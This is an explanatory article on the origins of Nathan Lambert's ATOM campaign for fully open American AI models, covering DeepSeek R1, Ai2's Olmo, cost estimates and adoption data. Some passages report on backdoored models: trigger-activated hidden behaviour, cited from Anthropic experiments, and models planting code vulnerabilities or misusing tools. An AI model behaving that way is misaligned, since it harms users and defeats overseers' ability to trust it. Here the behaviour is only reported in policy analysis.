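# How Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project for American open AI models began

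## Open models, Ai2 and the release of DeepSeek R1

The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) is a public campaign for the United States to fund and train leading AI models that anyone can download. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher then at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, launched it on 4 August 2025. He introduced it as a "community movement" in *Towards American Truly Open Models*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects, and said he was not raising money or founding an organisation.

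The campaign goes back to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 was open in some respects but not others, and much of Lambert's case for American models depends on that distinction.

### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it through further training, known as finetuning. The developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights private and let customers use the models only through an app or a paid interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and records of how its developers made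 it. Lambert (2026) makes the same distinctions in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, though he calls fully open models "open source" and treats openness as a spectrum.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use of a downloaded model, including commercial use. Meta's Llama models, the usual starting point for work on open models in 2023 and 2024, had more restrictive licences. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, users must follow an acceptable-use policy, and a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta nevertheless called Llama "open source". The Open Source Initiative objected in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the terms discriminate between users and restrict fields of use, and that newer versions shut out people in the European Union.

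DeepSeek R1 had the opposite strengths. DeepSeek (2025) released it under the MIT licence and invited others to train their own models on its outputs, which many AI companies forbid. It also called R1 "fully open-source", although it did not publish the training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later, longer version of the paper, describes the underlying model's training data as web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, but outsiders cannot search or reuse the data from a description. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative's standard, asks for information about training data but does not require full reproducibility, so a model can meet it without being fully open in the sense used here.

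Ai2's Olmo models are fully open. With *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released the weights, all the training data, the code, the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), under Apache 2.0 wherever they could. They did this for scientific reasons, since a researcher who wants to know when a model learned a concept, or whether it memorised a passage, needs the data and checkpoints as well as the weights. But the Olmo models were much smaller than R1. The largest in January 2025 had 13 billion parameters, and a version with 32 billion followed in March. R1 had 671 billion, of which it used 37 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). Lambert's proposal of July 2025 aimed to close that gap.

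### Nathan Lambert before R1

Lambert arrived at Berkeley in 2017 to study microelectromechanical systems, decided on arrival to switch to AI, and spent much of his doctorate finding people who would supervise him in it. He tells this story in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, written when he left the institute in 2026. In May 2022 he joined Hugging Face, whose website is the main place to distribute open models. After ChatGPT appeared, his blog post on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, went viral, and the company had him build a team around the subject. He moved to Ai2 in October 2023.

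At Ai2, Lambert worked on post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. In the summer of 2024 he began gathering colleagues for Tülu 3, a project that aimed to post-train Meta's Llama 3.1 base models better than Meta had. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tülu 3* that their 70-billion-parameter version averaged 76.2 across their tests, against 74.1 for Meta's. The 8-billion version also beat Meta's but scored slightly below Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ai2 published the post-training data, code and recipe, but the base models still came from Meta, on Meta's terms and without their training data. With Olmo 2, Ai2 applied the same recipe to its own base models. To get both projects finished, Lambert sent 40% more Slack messages than anyone else at the institute, which earned him an in-house award called "The Cat Herder".

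In Tülu 3, Lambert and his colleagues introduced a final training stage that they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a reward only when a checker confirms that its answer is correct, as it can in mathematics. When DeepSeek used the same idea on a far larger scale for R1, Lambert had the expertise to comment on it and a readership from two years of writing Interconnects every week.

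### DeepSeek R1 and the American reaction

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had the best-known model of this kind, o1, but had not explained how to train one. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a technical report and claimed that it performed as well as o1. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's prices for o1 were $15 and $60, about 27 times as high.

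To build R1, DeepSeek started from V3, a model it had released in December 2024, and first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero without any human-written examples of reasoning. For each question, the model produced 16 answers, and a program scored each one for correctness and format. The training algorithm then compared each score *r* with the rest of its group by computing an advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, and made answers with a positive advantage more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was awkward to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, Guo and colleagues added a few thousand readable examples at the start and further rounds of training on general tasks. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

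Lambert published his first reaction the next day, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). He called the release "a major transition point", because researchers outside the big laboratories now had a recipe to work from. He thought this was the first time since the image generator Stable Diffusion, in 2022, that the most discussed model in AI had come with such a generous licence. DeepSeek had not given details of its training data, which he considered "absolutely crucial", and he wrote that the research community needed open versions of it. He guessed that OpenAI, whose newer model o3 was not yet generally available, was still ahead, and put R1 "in the ballpark" of o1. The post is about research, mentions China only to say where DeepSeek comes from, and does not discuss American leadership.

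Elsewhere the reaction was about money and nationality. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million to train V3, and its free app overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store. On Monday 27 January, investors sold technology shares because they feared that good models would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" the day before, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wakeup call". Some of the alarm came from misreading the cost figure, which covered V3's final training run and did not show what it costs to develop a frontier model. Lambert had warned against this misreading on 9 January.

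At a House science subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April 2025, Tim Fist (2025) argued in his *Written Testimony* that Americans had overreacted. Fist, who directed emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, called the Sputnik comparison "technically misleading" because Sputnik was a leap in capability built on Soviet technology, whereas DeepSeek used American chips and was about eight months behind the best American models. The eight-month figure comes from comparing V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had similar test scores and had reportedly finished training that much earlier. It does not apply to R1, and Lambert had remarked in January on how soon after o1's release DeepSeek had matched it.

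Fist also argued that V3's low cost was not far off the industry's trend, but his own numbers give this claim less support. He estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months before, and that costs were falling fourfold per year. At that rate, costs would fall by a factor of about two and a half in eight months, so V3 was about four times cheaper than the trend would predict. His estimate of the Chinese lag has more support. Mahmood (2026), testifying to another House committee a year later, cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that put the average lag since 2023 at seven months.

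Others at the April hearing interpreted the same events differently. Adam Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute, another think tank, said he was "stunned" at how fast China had caught up, while Representative Haley Stevens (2025) said that R1 did not show that China had surpassed the United States, then added "Yet." Fist thought Chinese open models were important even with a lag of eight months. People had downloaded DeepSeek's models over 12 million times, against 24 million for Meta's, and large organisations that settle on one supplier tend to stay with it. Although Fist thought the shock was overblown, he wanted federal prizes for American developers who release their models openly, a proposal similar to what Lambert was by then asking for.

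### The essay of 5 February 2025

Two weeks after his first post on R1, Lambert published *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI* on Interconnects. It focused on the national question, which had been absent in January. He admitted that the piece had been "tricky to pull together" and contained some contradictions.

Lambert started from the position that open models are here to stay. If Western countries stopped releasing them, another power, not necessarily China, would "happily" do so, since many countries could afford to train a current-generation model. He thought the unsettled question was whose models people would use most, and that the answer could substantially influence societies, given how much of social life people now bring to language models. But he also wrote that the cost of relevant training was "skyrocketing", which makes the future of open models less certain, because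 fewer countries and companies can give away a leading model as the cost rises.

Meta was America's main supplier of open models, so its reasons for releasing them mattered. Lambert argued that Meta did not need Llama for its business, since it could use AI to improve its feeds and advertising whether or not it released a model. He found a better explanation in Mark Zuckerberg's recent statement to investors that there would be a global open-source standard and that it should be American for the sake of national advantage. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had given a similar reason for China, saying that it should contribute to technology and stop "freeriding". Lambert worried that a public company can spend on ideology only for so long, particularly once an investment boom ends. In a footnote, he granted that Meta also had a business motive, which was "commoditizing the complements"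 of its competitors, or giving away what they sell in order to weaken them. He listed this motive first among the reasons for open models in his Harvard lecture of October 2026, with Meta as an example. It is a fairly durable motive, but a company can drop a commercial strategy too, so the concern about relying on a single firm still holds.

Lambert warned that "we lose" if the United States confined model-sharing websites to its own territory, threatened people who release weights with prison, as a bill then proposed, or penalised companies whose models ended up in use in China. He thought weights were the wrong thing to control because running powerful AI takes a great deal of computing power. He estimated that one query to OpenAI's Deep Research tool cost about a dollar, against about a cent for an ordinary ChatGPT question, and expected the cost to rise another hundredfold. He therefore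 argued that a government that wants to limit what an adversary does with AI should limit the adversary's access to chips. He made an exception for measurable harm to society, and conceded that models might one day become so easy to run that the weights alone would be enough to cause it. The dispute over whether open release is safe came up again with his July proposal.

In the essay that made the founding argument for his campaign, Lambert called himself an advocate of openness but declined to call himself an optimist about it "winning". He expected open models to fall further behind the frontier as training grew more expensive, and he pointed out that something like R1 had happened only once in the two years since ChatGPT. He thought R1 came so close partly because DeepSeek released its models almost as soon as they were ready, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent time on safety testing. Most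 people who used open models did so through someone else's hosted service, so openness itself was not what had attracted them. Lambert wanted open models to improve through use in ways that closed ones could not, but he had only two tentative ideas for how: letting users see the training data so they could steer a model better, and making finetuning for a specific task much cheaper.

He was just as cautious about China. The fear was that the Chinese government could have a laboratory train hidden behaviour into weights that American companies then build on. Lambert wrote that there was "absolutely no evidence of this to date", but that proves little if nobody can reliably find a backdoor. Fist told Congress that there is no good way of detecting them, and cited experiments in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular date or setting triggered different behaviour.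 Lambert did not ask for a ban. American companies had raced to host R1, and he thought it would be far easier to encourage better Western models than to stop companies from using Chinese ones.

Lambert described the rush to adopt R1 as "the system working as intended". But he argued that if Americans were concerned about their future ability to use models from China, building openly was the only way forward. In that case, he asked Western governments to fund more than the largest companies, and to invest in open research and in "public-sector coalitions" building alternatives to DeepSeek. He did not specify a budget, a model size or a date. Ai2, a nonprofit that trained fully open models, was an obvious candidate for such money, though Lambert did not name it and noted at one point that he was not speaking for his employer.

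## The American DeepSeek Project of July 2025

On 4 July 2025, Lambert set a budget, a model size and a date for his idea of an American alternative to DeepSeek in the Interconnects post *The American DeepSeek Project*, a name he did not coin.

### Where the phrase came from

About three months earlier, the technology writer Daniel Jeffries had opened his essay *How to Build an American DeepSeek and Why We Need It Now* with the sentence "We need an American DeepSeek." In OpenAgents' *American DeepSeek?*, a video response to Lambert's post, the chief executive of a small American AI company said Jeffries's essay came out in April and the idea had been floating around for a while, so Jeffries may not have been the first to suggest it either.

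Jeffries had a more commercial plan than Lambert. He wanted "half a dozen" American open-source companies to buy large clusters of chips and cover their costs by renting out the capacity they were not using for training, much as Amazon had turned its skill at running data centres into a cloud business. Lambert wanted a single model for researchers, preferably made by a nonprofit. Both men feared that Americans would build on Chinese models if there were no good American alternative.

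In the spring Jeffries still expected Meta to offer one and predicted that Llama 4 would "likely deliver amazing results", but it did not. By July, reporters wrote that Meta's executives had discussed investing less in Llama and using competitors' models instead, although a spokesperson said the company remained committed to Llama. The head of OpenAgents said he had felt no urgency while Meta anchored the open ecosystem, but that he felt it now.

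Meanwhile, researchers were moving to Alibaba's Qwen. Lambert titled an Interconnects post on 28 April "Qwen 3: The new open standard", and in a live interview on 9 July he said that almost everyone had begun building on Qwen over the previous three to five months. Alibaba released dozens of models, starting at about 500 million parameters, so a researcher with few chips could nearly always find one of the right size. Llama 2 and 3 had once filled that role. Lambert said DeepSeek's models had not, because they were so large that few people tried to finetune them. The model he was proposing to build would be the same size, so it could have the same problem.

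### The target, the cost and the deadline

Lambert's goal was to have a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek V3 and R1 within two years, or by July 2027. He estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million, most of it for computing power. He wanted to do the work at Ai2 but wrote that it would take "far more than just us". He also wrote that on current trends the future he described had a "diminishing, minute probability".

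Lambert did not break the estimate down. Even its low end is more than 16 times the cost DeepSeek reported for V3, though DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run. When Lambert joined Jordan Schneider on *Overfit*, a series on Schneider's ChinaTalk podcast, the episode notes used the low end of his range, billing the episode as an explanation of why he "just needs $100m to take on Deepseek".

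In the interview of 9 July, Lambert compared the sum with the pay packages Meta was offering star AI researchers. He said a couple of those packages would fund a whole research ecosystem built around a fully open American model. The interviewers asked what would stop a well-funded nonprofit from turning into a business, as OpenAI had. He answered that many of Ai2's leaders were also professors at the University of Washington, and that the institute would fall apart if they tried to turn it into a business. He thought moving talented people into a new government laboratory would be very hard, so it would be better to double or triple an existing team's computing power. He expected Nvidia and AMD to have the strongest reasons to help, because if Alibaba began to work closely with Huawei, researchers who followed Qwen would end up learning Huawei's chips and software.

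Near the start of the post, Lambert set the target as the "scale and performance" of current frontier models, but he later explained that his reference point was scale, not performance. He reasoned that the models people actually use had stopped growing much while training methods kept improving, so a developer who trained a model of DeepSeek's size in 2027 would get far better results than DeepSeek had in 2024. He wanted fully open models by 2027 with the abilities of 2025, roughly those of V3 or the recent Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro models, and was not asking anyone to give away the best model of 2027. When he wrote the post, the best fully open models were only catching up with the original GPT-4, from 2023.

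He argued that two-year-old abilities would still be useful because the industry was turning towards agents, which are programs that call one or more models many times to carry out a task. Open-source developers are better placed to improve an agent than a model, since different people can swap and refine an agent's parts. But the open models first had to reach a threshold of competence while new companies were still choosing what to build on.

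Parameter counts are easy to check, which helps in judging whether Lambert has met his goal, but they are a poor guide to quality. BLOOM, a fully open model released in 2022 by an international group of researchers, had 176 billion parameters, but by 2025 much smaller models outperformed it.

### Why fully open, and why American

Lambert argued that researchers build on the models they can study, so new ideas would come from wherever the best open models were. Those models were increasingly Chinese, and in his view Chinese models could not be fully trusted. The leading American models were closed, which he thought concentrated power in a few companies. He saw a fully open American model as an answer to both problems.

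History supported Lambert's argument about research, since much of the progress behind ChatGPT came from work that Google and others published freely until about 2022. Now that American companies had stopped publishing, he thought the next breakthrough as important as the Transformer, the 2017 Google design on which modern language models rest, would probably have ties to Chinese models, chips or companies. The rush to Qwen shows that researchers follow what is available, but not that they need full openness, because Alibaba does not publish Qwen's training data. Lambert's own list of the most important open models for research, in his 2026 Harvard lecture, included several versions of Llama and Qwen released without their training data. Nor does the rush to Qwen show that researchers need a very large model. A family of small American open-weight models might have won back more of them than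 one fully open model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Lambert granted that "some of this still works with open weight models", and his stronger argument for publishing everything was that it spreads the knowledge of how to train a model.

He gave three reasons for distrusting Chinese models. First, nobody will ever be able to prove that they cannot plant vulnerabilities in code or misuse the tools they control, though he thought this "very unlikely in the near future". Second, Chinese companies will not answer as fully to American courts over matters such as copyright and deepfakes. Third, export controls limit these companies' access to American chips, so they will gradually adapt their models to a rival software ecosystem. The first reason applies to any set of weights, including American ones. Publishing the training data helps, but confirming that a model came from that data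 would require repeating a training run that costs millions of dollars. The other two reasons depend on the developer's country and apply even if there is no hidden sabotage.

Jeffries had dismissed much of this worry in April. Perplexity, an AI search company, had finetuned the censorship out of R1, and he wrote that anyone competent could remove such bias in days. Lambert replied in July that many of the problems he had listed could not be fixed this way, and he named Perplexity's model as his example. A year later he sounded more like Jeffries when he and Kevin Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (June 2026), told a general audience that open models are safer because more engineers can "tune out unwanted model behaviors, like censorship". The two positions are partly compatible, because testers can detect censorship and confirm that it is gone, but they can't do this with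 a well-hidden backdoor. Still, Lambert's emphasis changed as he went from arguing for a replacement for Chinese models in 2025 to defending Americans' right to use them in 2026.

Lambert's argument about power was the least developed. He compared AI to electricity, something too basic to leave in a few hands, but admitted that he was "fighting gravity" because the corporations would win and open models could affect only by how much. Someone who downloads a model of DeepSeek's size must still rent expensive chips to run it, often from the same large companies. But they can change suppliers, which limits what a closed company can charge or forbid. This argument doesn't require the model to be American, and the head of OpenAgents, who otherwise supported the project, objected to the word "American" because he thought the ideal mattered regardless of country.

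Lambert admitted that the name "American DeepSeek" was "stretching words" so that a broad public would recognise it. The comparison also understated his plan, because he intended to publish his training data, which DeepSeek had never done. He replaced the name a month later.

### Whether open release is safe

A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and anyone with the weights can train away its safeguards. Lambert argued in July 2025 that society needs new ways to limit misuse but should not leave the job to corporations alone. He compared restricting AI to a select few with the effort to contain nuclear weapons, which he said in a footnote "didn't really work", and he expected AI to be far harder to monitor. He thought robustness could come only from designing systems on the assumption that AI is everywhere. The nuclear comparison is open to challenge, because only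 nine states have such weapons eight decades after the first, and many people would call that a partial success.

In February, Lambert had made an exception for measurable harm, by which he meant immediate damage to the information ecosystem or other infrastructure. That exception applies too late, because by the time anyone has measured the harm, nobody can recall the model that caused it. Lambert gave an example in April 2026, when he wrote that open image models were "well past the first red line" because people use them to make sexual deepfakes without consent. Those models are still readily available, even though the harm is known.

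The project he proposed in July 2025 would have raised this problem only mildly, because its model was to arrive about two years behind the closed frontier. The dispute sharpened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company gave access to only a few partners. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert pointed out that similar alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4 had come and gone. He called the 6 to 18 months by which open models trail closed ones "a total blessing", because the delay gives people time to prepare. He guessed that running a model of this class would take on the order of 100 H100s, Nvidia's AI chips, and cost about $10,000 a day, which would stop a teenager but not a government or a successful criminal group. He conceded that hacking was a more tangible danger than the earlier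 ones and might be a red line that makes releasing the most capable models "morally grey".

By July he was more worried about regulation. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) predicted on July 12 that the United States would probably ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully stronger than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 by January 2027. He thought a ban would backfire because attackers could still download the models abroad while law-abiding Americans went without. He argued that only a global agreement could limit how strong open models become. He also accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" with its campaign against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

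Other companies also argued for open models that month. Microsoft (2026) and its co-signatories wrote in an open letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI. Many of them would profit from cheap open models, just as Anthropic profits from closed ones.

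Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied in late July. He denied that his company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would be pointless, because those businesses are not the likely attackers. But he rejected the signatories' assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared the reverse, because someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and thought that even China might agree to take part. Lawfare repeated an Axios report in which an unnamed source close to the Trump administration claimed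 that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months, but Amodei's denial covers only Anthropic.

Amodei and Lambert therefore agree that an American ban would not stop attackers. But when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, Lambert would allow its release until there is evidence of harm, while Amodei would have developers test it first. Amodei's position is stronger, at least for the strongest models, because release is irreversible. Lambert reasonably fears that once officials have a right to review models, they will clear open ones more slowly than closed ones, whose makers lobby more effectively. Amodei spoke favourably of proposals to exempt less capable models from testing, and a fully open model two years behind the frontier, as Lambert had proposed, would be a natural candidate.

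### The White House AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, less than three weeks after Lambert's proposal, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. Officials wrote that America needed "leading open models founded on American values", which could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value". Lambert responded the same day in an Interconnects post, *The White House's plan for open models & AI research in the U.S.*, and called this passage "entirely the motivation" for his project. He had helped write Ai2's response to the White House's February request for comments and had spoken privately with White House staff. Officials had therefore heard from him, but the plan was in preparation long before his July proposal, and there is no sign that the proposal influenced it.

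The administration promised less than its language suggested. It let developers decide whether to release a model, and proposed a better financial market for computing power so that startups and universities would not need to sign long contracts. It also planned to expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time, data and access to models, and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. It did not commit money to training an open model. FedScoop (2025), which covers technology in the federal government, noted that the plan did not specifically encourage federal agencies to use open models.

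Lambert welcomed the plan but saw that a large pool of computing power would do little for a project like his if officials divided it among hundreds of universities, because none would have enough to train a large model. He also thought that a country hoping to lead in research should have dealt with immigration, since many researchers could no longer get visas in time for conferences in the United States. The officials asked for Chinese models to be evaluated for Communist Party talking points but held back from other measures, and he took this restraint to mean that a ban on Qwen or DeepSeek was unlikely for the time being.

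In the same post he gave himself "~18 months" to finish the American DeepSeek Project. Eighteen months from that day is late January 2027, about half a year before the original deadline.

### Progress by December 2026

Ai2 released its next flagship, Olmo 3, on 20 November 2025. In the announcement, Ai2 promised the entire "model flow", with full traceability back to the training data, so Olmo 3 met Lambert's standard of openness. But its largest version had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of DeepSeek V3's 671 billion. The difference in computation is smaller, since V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, but Lambert had chosen total size as his measure, and Ai2 had not trained a model anywhere near that large.

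Lambert's selective list of key research models, which he showed at Harvard in October 2026, includes no larger fully open American model, and its latest fully open entry is still Olmo 3. Nvidia's Nemotron models come close to qualifying, but Lambert noted that the company releases "not all of the data".

American companies have built models of that size but have not made them fully open. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, called it the best American open-weight model in a while, though still behind the strongest Chinese one. Amazon attached an acceptable-use policy and a licence that requires some commercial users to share revenue, so Ergo is neither fully open nor as free to use as DeepSeek R1 was.

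Ai2 has pursued other work. At a language-model conference in October, Ai2 (2026) presented Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo, along with AI tools for scientists. The releases it announced on 30 November were training tools, research agents and multimodal systems. Lambert had left Ai2 in June. In a 2026 essay included in the Play Podcasts directory's listing for his show, he wrote that the investment required to train truly frontier-scale models had "already begun to push away non-profits".

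## What the ATOM memo argued in August 2025

On 4 August 2025, Lambert published the ATOM memo in Interconnects. He called the new campaign the "mature evolution" of the American DeepSeek Project, which was then one month old. He had changed most of his requests during that month.

| | American DeepSeek Project, July 2025 | ATOM memo, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | One fully open model | Open models at the frontier, plus related models in smaller sizes |
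| Resources | $100 million to $500 million | At least one lab with 10,000 or more leading GPUs |
| Deadline | Two years | 6 to 12 months |
| Performance | The level of 2025, by 2027 | "the best models in the world" |
| Openness | Full release required | Full release is the "best outcome" |

Lambert set the shorter deadline because he feared that habits and costs would turn against American models if the country waited.

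He also relaxed his standard of openness. In the memo's subtitle he promised "fully open models", but in the passage on what the country needs, he wrote only that the best outcome would be for labs to release their training data, checkpoints and code along with the weights. A lab that released only weights would fall short of the ideal but still help the cause. This allowed large companies that would never publish their data to contribute, but it fit poorly with his complaint that American researchers lacked domestic models of which they had "complete knowledge".

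### The case for concentrated computing power

Lambert began, as he had in July, by claiming that researchers build on the models available to them. He thought closed companies did extraordinary work but spent most of their resources on the next model, while outside researchers pursued ideas that might take two, five or ten years to produce results. To show how these researchers depended on Chinese models, he cited reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the technique from Tülu 3, which had become the most exciting topic in the field. People mostly studied it on Alibaba's Qwen models, which were good at mathematics and code.

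Lambert repeated his complaint that American companies now shared less of their research, and described how quickly their open models had fallen behind. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3 was better than any open Chinese model. A year later, DeepSeek and Qwen were trading first place, with Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Tencent close behind. Lambert thought the country had sent Meta as "a solo athlete" to race against a team, and he did not blame the company for its disappointing Llama 4.

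As a remedy, Lambert proposed concentrating a great deal of computing power in very few places. Training a large model takes thousands of connected chips for weeks, and a lab needs more chips for the experiments it uses to decide what to train next. He estimated that a lab would need a staff of fifty to a few hundred and at least about 10,000 GPUs. The largest models would have 200 to 600 billion parameters or more and use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the model for each token. Smaller models in the same family would run on less powerful hardware, including phones.

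This is why Lambert thought the National AI Research Resource was important but insufficient. It spreads computing time widely, an objection he had also made to the White House's plan. If officials shared 10,000 GPUs equally among 200 universities, each would get 50, which is enough to finetune a small model but far too few to train a leading one. Lambert wanted "concentrated bets" like China's, but spread across several centres rather than placed in one organisation, so that the centres could learn from one another and the country would not depend on a single team's success.

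The arithmetic supports his point about spreading the money thinly, but he gave no evidence that 10,000 is the right threshold, or that computing power was what American open models lacked. Meta is one of the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips, and Llama 4 still disappointed. Google and Microsoft also had plenty of chips and chose to release small models. For companies like these, the important part of Lambert's formula was the second half, the "directive to release the models openly".

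### What 10,000 GPUs would cost

Lambert did not price the cluster in the memo, but his February essay in Interconnects has the figures for a rough estimate. He valued an H100 at about $40,000 and put the cost of using one at $2 an hour:

- To buy: 10,000 × $40,000 = $400 million.
- To rent for a year: 10,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours = about $175 million.

Both sums fall within the range he had given in July. The rent would exceed the purchase price after two years and a few months, though a buyer must also pay for a building, networking and electricity.

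He gave the Washington Post a lower figure, estimating that access to 10,000 state-of-the-art GPUs would cost "at least $100 million", according to the article quoted in Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*. One reader of the site pointed out that this comes to $10,000 per chip, a quarter of Lambert's own valuation, so it cannot be a purchase price. It makes sense as rent, since at $20,000 an hour for the whole cluster, $100 million lasts 5,000 hours, or about seven months, which is within the memo's deadline of 6 to 12 months. But Lambert wanted the country to "maintain" a lab, and three years of rent would come to about $525 million, excluding salaries and data. The memo also mentions "multiple clusters" of this size, and each additional cluster would add $175 million a year.

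The cluster is far larger than a single training run requires. At $2 an hour, the $5 million often quoted for DeepSeek V3's final training run buys 2.5 million chip-hours, which 10,000 chips would use up in ten or eleven days. A lab would use the chips for the rest of the year on experiments, failed attempts, smaller models and the next large run.

### Downloads, derivatives and rankings

To show that America was losing its lead, Lambert cited how often people downloaded models, how often they built on them, and how well the models performed.

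For the first, he collected the daily Hugging Face download history of three American developers (Meta, Google and Microsoft), two Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek) and one European one (Mistral). By August 2025 the American and Chinese models each had about 300 million downloads and the European models about 100 million, and the Chinese total was growing fastest. Qwen had gained on Llama quickly. People downloaded the Llama 2 models 60 million times and the competing early Qwen models 10 million times, although there were twice as many Qwen models. In the next generation, Llama 3 led Qwen 2.5 by only 20 million, with both above 120 million.

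The figures for derivatives changed faster. Early in 2024, Chinese models were the base for 10% to 30% of the new finetuned models on Hugging Face each month. By August 2025, Qwen alone accounted for more than 40%, and Llama's share had fallen to 15% from nearly 50% in the autumn of 2024. Lambert opened the memo by saying that America "has lost its lead" in adoption. In his data, America was level in total downloads and still ahead in total derivatives, so it had lost the lead only in the current rate of adoption. The distinction soon mattered little, because Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads in September, according to a later chart on the campaign's website, The ATOM Project.

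Lambert cited two public rankings of model performance. On LMArena, visitors choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and the ten highest-rated open models were all Chinese. Artificial Analysis combines scores from many tests, and its top three open models were Chinese. LMArena measures which answers people prefer, and those aren't always correct. A developer with several versions of a model can also take several places in either ranking. Still, the two methods have different weaknesses, and both put Chinese models first among open models.

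The download figures are harder to interpret because Hugging Face counts requests for files, not people or useful work. A company's automated tests may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a hosting company can download a large model once and serve it to millions of customers. Small models therefore dominate the totals. Among models of known size, those under a billion parameters have had 83% of all downloads and those over 100 billion have had 1%, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's review of the summer of 2026. The count understates the importance of a developer like DeepSeek, which makes a few very large models. In June 2025 DeepSeek's V3 and R1 produced up to three quarters of the tokens in one set of data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models, though DeepSeek had far fewer downloads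 than Qwen or Llama.

Derivatives are better evidence of serious use, since someone has to train and publish each one. But a company that finetunes a model for its own use has no reason to publish the result. Lambert has become more cautious about all such figures. In *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026), he calls the available measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise". They can show a large shift, such as the one from Llama to Qwen, but not how much economic activity depends on Chinese models.

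### Five Chinese labs and one American champion

Lambert wrote that China had "5 amazing open labs" while America had Meta. This was already an exaggeration, because the memo also named Google's Gemma as a leading American open model and counted downloads of Microsoft's models. The claim looked even less accurate the next day, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The two models had about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters and were released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Industry leaders told Axios' *AI+* (2025) that the release moved the United States forward in its race with China. Lambert titled his own post about the release "OpenAI validates the open ecosystem (finally)".

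OpenAI did not publish the training data for gpt-oss, so the release would have failed the July standard, but it counted as a contribution under the August one. By 23 May 2026 people had downloaded the larger version 37.8 million times, six times as often as any other model between 100 and 250 billion parameters, and the smaller version was also the most downloaded in its size class. A single company had achieved this with two models and no new public programme behind it, which suggests that a shortage of willing companies had held America back at least as much as a shortage of chips.

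On 23 November 2025 the campaign added a list of American developers to its website. It named 13 groups that were clearly active, from IBM and Nvidia to small companies such as Liquid AI, and four whose position was unclear. By this count, the United States had about as many labs releasing high-quality models as China, which had around 20. But many American labs released smaller models under more restrictive licences, with "a far more muted impact".

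This diagnosis differs from the one in August and is better, at least on size, since the models from Ai2, Google, IBM and Microsoft were mostly small. The list gives less support to the complaint about licences. Ai2, IBM and OpenAI used Apache 2.0, Microsoft often used MIT, and only a few of the others, such as Google and Liquid AI, attached conditions. One of the 13, Reflection, had not yet released a model.

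The campaign introduced the list with a note calling the rest of the text "evergreen and accurate". In the list, it put Meta among the unclear cases, with "crickets since the Llama 4 fiasco", but the older text below still described Meta as America's champion and credited China with five labs.

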